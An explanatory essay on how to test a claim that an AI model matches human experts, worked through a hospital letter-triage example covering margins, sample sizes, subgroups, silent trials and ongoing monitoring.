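Careless testing is a greater danger in a test of parity than in a test of whether one treatment is better. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for consultation until May 2026, warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Suppose the nurses are right 90% of the time and the model 80%, but whoever marks the answers mismarks one in four at random. The measured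 scores will be 70% and 65%, which halves the gap. Having crowd workers judge translations one sentence at a time, as Microsoft did, may have had a similar effect.

#### Choosing the margin

*Superiority and non-inferiority* sets the margin at the smallest difference that matters to patients and doctors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI decision models, uses a margin of 2 points to compare accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

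A 2-point margin is strict by the standards of medicine. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among 58 trials that compared proportions. Against nurses who get 10% of letters wrong, a model that gets almost 18% wrong would pass with an 8-point margin. Even with a 2-point margin, a model could pass while making up to a fifth more errors than the nurses.

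Another method derives the margin from how much human experts differ. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) describes it for software that detects seizures in newborns. The method measures how far experts' scores differ when each is compared with the same colleague, repeats this for every colleague, and uses the smallest resulting limit as the margin. Taking the smallest prevents one erratic expert from making the test easy.

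The European Medicines Agency warns against choosing a margin merely because a trial of affordable size could meet it. Researchers who cannot run a large enough trial should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to.

A margin in percentage points doesn't work for very rare errors. If a passport gate should accept no more than one stranger in 100,000, a 2-point margin would allow about 2,000 in 100,000. The margin has to be a ratio instead, such as twice the human rate. The rule of three means the test will also need a very large number of cases.

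### How many cases a test needs

When the two sides judge separate samples, the number of cases needed on each side is

n = (a + b)² × [h(1 − h) + s(1 − s)] / (s − h + m)²

where h is the accuracy of the people, s that of the system and m the margin. The value of a is 1.96 for a one-sided test at 2.5%, which means that a system exactly 2 points worse than the nurses would pass one time in 40. The value of b is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning that a system with the accuracy s would pass four times in five. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a formula of this kind for medical devices.

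If nurses and model are both right 90% of the time and the margin is 2 points,

n = 2.8² × 0.18 / 0.02² ≈ 3,530

letters per side. The number depends heavily on the margin.

| Margin | Letters per side |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 565 |
| 2 points | 3,530 |
| 1 point | 14,100 |

Medical trials do reach such sizes. *GRACE*, a British trial of compression stockings for preventing blood clots, also has a margin of 2 points. With clots expected in 8% of patients and a target power of 90%, it needs 7,736 patients in all, before any allowance for missing data.

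A system that is clearly better than people needs a much smaller test. If the model's true accuracy is 95% and the nurses' is 90%, about 220 letters per side are enough to show that the model is no more than 2 points worse.

The hospital also needs fewer letters if the nurses and the model sort the same ones. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends such paired comparisons, as does *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026). The term in square brackets then becomes the share of letters that exactly one side gets right. If each side missorts 10% of the letters, and 6% are missorted by both, that share is 4% + 4% = 8%, and about 1,570 letters are enough. The saving depends on the same letters being hard for both the nurses and the model. Kang and colleagues found some support for such overlap. Among models that read image and question together,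 the more accurate ones tended to miss the same questions as people with unlimited viewing time, more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and counts them as a million experiments instead of one. Letters from the same family doctor are also not independent, because they resemble each other. A standard correction divides the number of letters by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of letters per doctor and r measures how alike one doctor's letters are, from 0 to 1. With 100 letters from each of 36 doctors and r = 0.02, the 3,600 letters carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

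### Separate results for each group

Suppose a tenth of the letters concern patients over 80. A test with 3,530 letters per side will contain about 353 such letters per side. If the model is as good as the nurses for these patients, the test has only a 14% chance of showing this with a margin of 2 points. The margin would have to be at least 6.3 points to give the usual 80% chance.

To give older patients the same protection as everyone else, the hospital needs 3,530 letters about them per side. Because these make up a tenth of all letters, a random sample would need about 35,300 letters to include that many. It is cheaper to collect extra letters about older patients, analyse them separately, and give them a weight of a tenth in the overall score.

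If the hospital tests five separate groups with 80% power each, a model that equals the nurses in every group will pass all five tests only about a third of the time. An interval for each group is therefore more informative than a single verdict of "fair" or "unfair", because it separates groups where the hospital has found a problem from groups where it has too few letters to know.

If the National Physical Laboratory used equivalence tests to judge whether a face recognition system is equitable, a smaller test would be harder to pass instead of easier. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses equivalence tests to compare a detection model's results across demographic groups, with a margin chosen for that purpose.

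### People and system together

If nurses will see the model's answers before they decide, the hospital needs to know how accurate the nurses are when they use the model. The model's own score does not measure this. Experiments with face recognition and medical chatbots have found that people did worse with a system than the system did alone. Ho and colleagues call this source of error "institutional shift". Two police forces can run the same software on the same pictures and get different results because their staff use it differently.

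They recommend randomized experiments that vary what the staff see. One compares decisions made with and without the system. In another, only some reviewers are told that software selected a candidate. If those reviewers accept more matches than the others, they are trusting the software too much. A third shuffles the confidence scores to test whether reviewers pay attention to them. The hospital should run the third experiment on old letters, so that a false score cannot delay anyone's treatment.

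*CrownGen* (2025) shows how to compare AI-assisted work with expert work using a margin set in advance. Readers scored dental crowns from 1 to 3 in 26 cases, each with one crown that an expert had designed by hand and one designed with AI assistance. The team set a margin of 0.10 points before the analysis. This was the right comparison for a laboratory that would use the software to assist with design, but 26 cases could easily miss a fault that affects one crown in 50.

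### A silent trial and later checks

The model should then run on new letters as they arrive, for some weeks, while the nurses work as usual and nobody sees its answers. This silent trial puts no patient at risk. It can reveal problems that a test on stored letters would miss, such as a scanner that produces unreadable pages or a connection that fails on busy mornings. The hospital can add old letters with known answers to measure how many urgent ones the model misses, as the Metropolitan Police did when its own staff walked past the cameras.

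A silent trial doesn't show how nurses would react to the answers, so a small live pilot should follow it. A pilot may also show that another solution works better. According to Ho and colleagues, the US border agency compared face recognition with iris scans and fingerprints at a border crossing.

Measurement has to continue after release because the letters and the model will change. Ho and colleagues want vendors to document every change to a model or its training data as a new release, which the buyer may have to test again. Raji and Fried found that audit procedures for face recognition did not mention timing, which leaves nobody responsible for the next check. The hospital could have a specialist review 100 random letters a month and decide in advance how many missed urgent letters would make it switch the model off.

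### From "matches human experts" to a full statement

With these steps complete, the company could replace its slogan with a statement like the following, in which all the figures are invented.

> Version 3.2 of the model sorted 3,600 consecutive letters to one hospital's heart clinic as urgent or routine. Twelve nurses from the clinic's normal rota, paid their usual wage, sorted the same letters, 300 each. They took about two minutes per letter and could open the patient's record, while the model read only the letter. Three specialists judged the answers without knowing their source. The testers fixed the model's threshold and a margin of 2 points beforehand, and counted unreadable letters as errors. The model was right about 90.5% of the letters and the nurses about 90.0%, a difference of +0.5 points (95% interval −0.5 to +1.5), so the model met the margin for overall accuracy. It missed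 94 of the 720 urgent letters (13.1%), and the nurses missed 72 (10.0%), a difference of 3.1 points (0.3 to 5.8). It wrongly marked 248 routine letters as urgent, and the nurses 288. For the 360 letters about patients over 80, it was 2.8 points less accurate than the nurses (6.2 less to 0.7 more), so the test does not show parity for them. The intervals treat the letters as independent. Nobody has tested the model at other hospitals or measured how well nurses work with it.

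The model matched the nurses in overall accuracy, so the slogan was defensible. But the hospital had decided that one missed urgent letter is as bad as ten false alarms. With that weighting, the nurses' errors added up to 10 × 72 + 288 = 1,008 points and the model's to 10 × 94 + 248 = 1,188, which is 18% more. A hospital that read only the slogan could have bought a system that was worse for its purpose.

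Existing standards cover most of these details. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and their working conditions. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included several of the details, though inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

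The extension of the CONSORT guidelines to non-inferiority trials in medicine is a model for the statistics in a parity claim. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, researchers should report the margin, how they chose it, how they calculated the sample size, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. Krishnamachari also recommends showing where a method does not help, and argues that this makes the other results more credible.

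### Objections and a cheaper version

Few hospitals can ask three specialists to read 3,600 letters, but to measure the difference between the nurse's and the model's scores, the specialists need to read only the letters on which the two disagree. When nurse and model give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, both are right or both are wrong, so that letter doesn't affect the difference. In the invented test, they disagreed about 360 letters. Reading a random sample of the other letters as well would give a fair estimate of overall accuracy.

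Failing to test can also do serious harm, often to other people. Raji and colleagues describe a system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people wrongly accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state did not clear him until two years later. Raji and colleagues argue that people should ask whether a product works before they weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

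Delay is a more serious objection when the system is better than the present service, since patients lose something in every month of testing. But the test can then be short, as the figure of 220 letters shows. The testers can also plan early looks at the results. *GRACE* will check its data when it has recruited 40% and 65% of its patients and may stop at either point. Testers have to schedule these looks before the test starts, because a tester who looks every day and stops at the first good result will accept too many bad systems.

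Most of the procedure doesn't require companies to reveal their training data or models, which they may consider secret, or hospitals to reveal patient information, which they must protect. The hospital can run the model on its own letters without seeing how it works, and publish the totals. If a buyer wants to know how a face recognition system's training pictures differ from the buyer's own, Ho and colleagues suggest that the vendor first publish a hash of each picture, a code that identifies the picture without revealing it. The buyer then chooses codes at random and the vendor discloses those pictures, so the vendor can't select a flattering sample.

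The hardest objection is that frontier models change every few months, so a result may be out of date before anyone publishes it. But the hospital can reuse the expensive parts of the test: the letters, the nurses' answers and the specialists' verdicts. Each new version only has to sort the letters again, and specialists read any new disagreements. The set must stay private, and the hospital should replace some of the letters from time to time, as Declerck and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version that should fail will pass by chance. If 20 versions are all exactly 2 points worse than the nurses and each is tested on a fresh sample, the probability that at least one passes is about 40%. A retest should therefore use a stricter limit or confirm a pass on a second sample. A buyer won't know to retest if the supplier changes the model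 without notice, so the contract should require notice.

A small clinic can run a useful test in a few days. The model sorts the clinic's latest 300 letters, which nurses have already sorted as usual, using a threshold fixed beforehand. A specialist reads only the letters on which the model and the nurses disagree, perhaps 30, without knowing who gave which answer. If the model and the nurses are equally accurate, this test has a nearly 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than 5 points worse. It is too small for a margin of 2 points or for separate results by age. If 60 of the letters are urgent and the model misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in 20. If the test shows the model is within the 5-point margin, the clinic can report "within 5 points of our nurses on 300 letters", which is enough to justify a silent trial but not to let the model sort letters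 alone.
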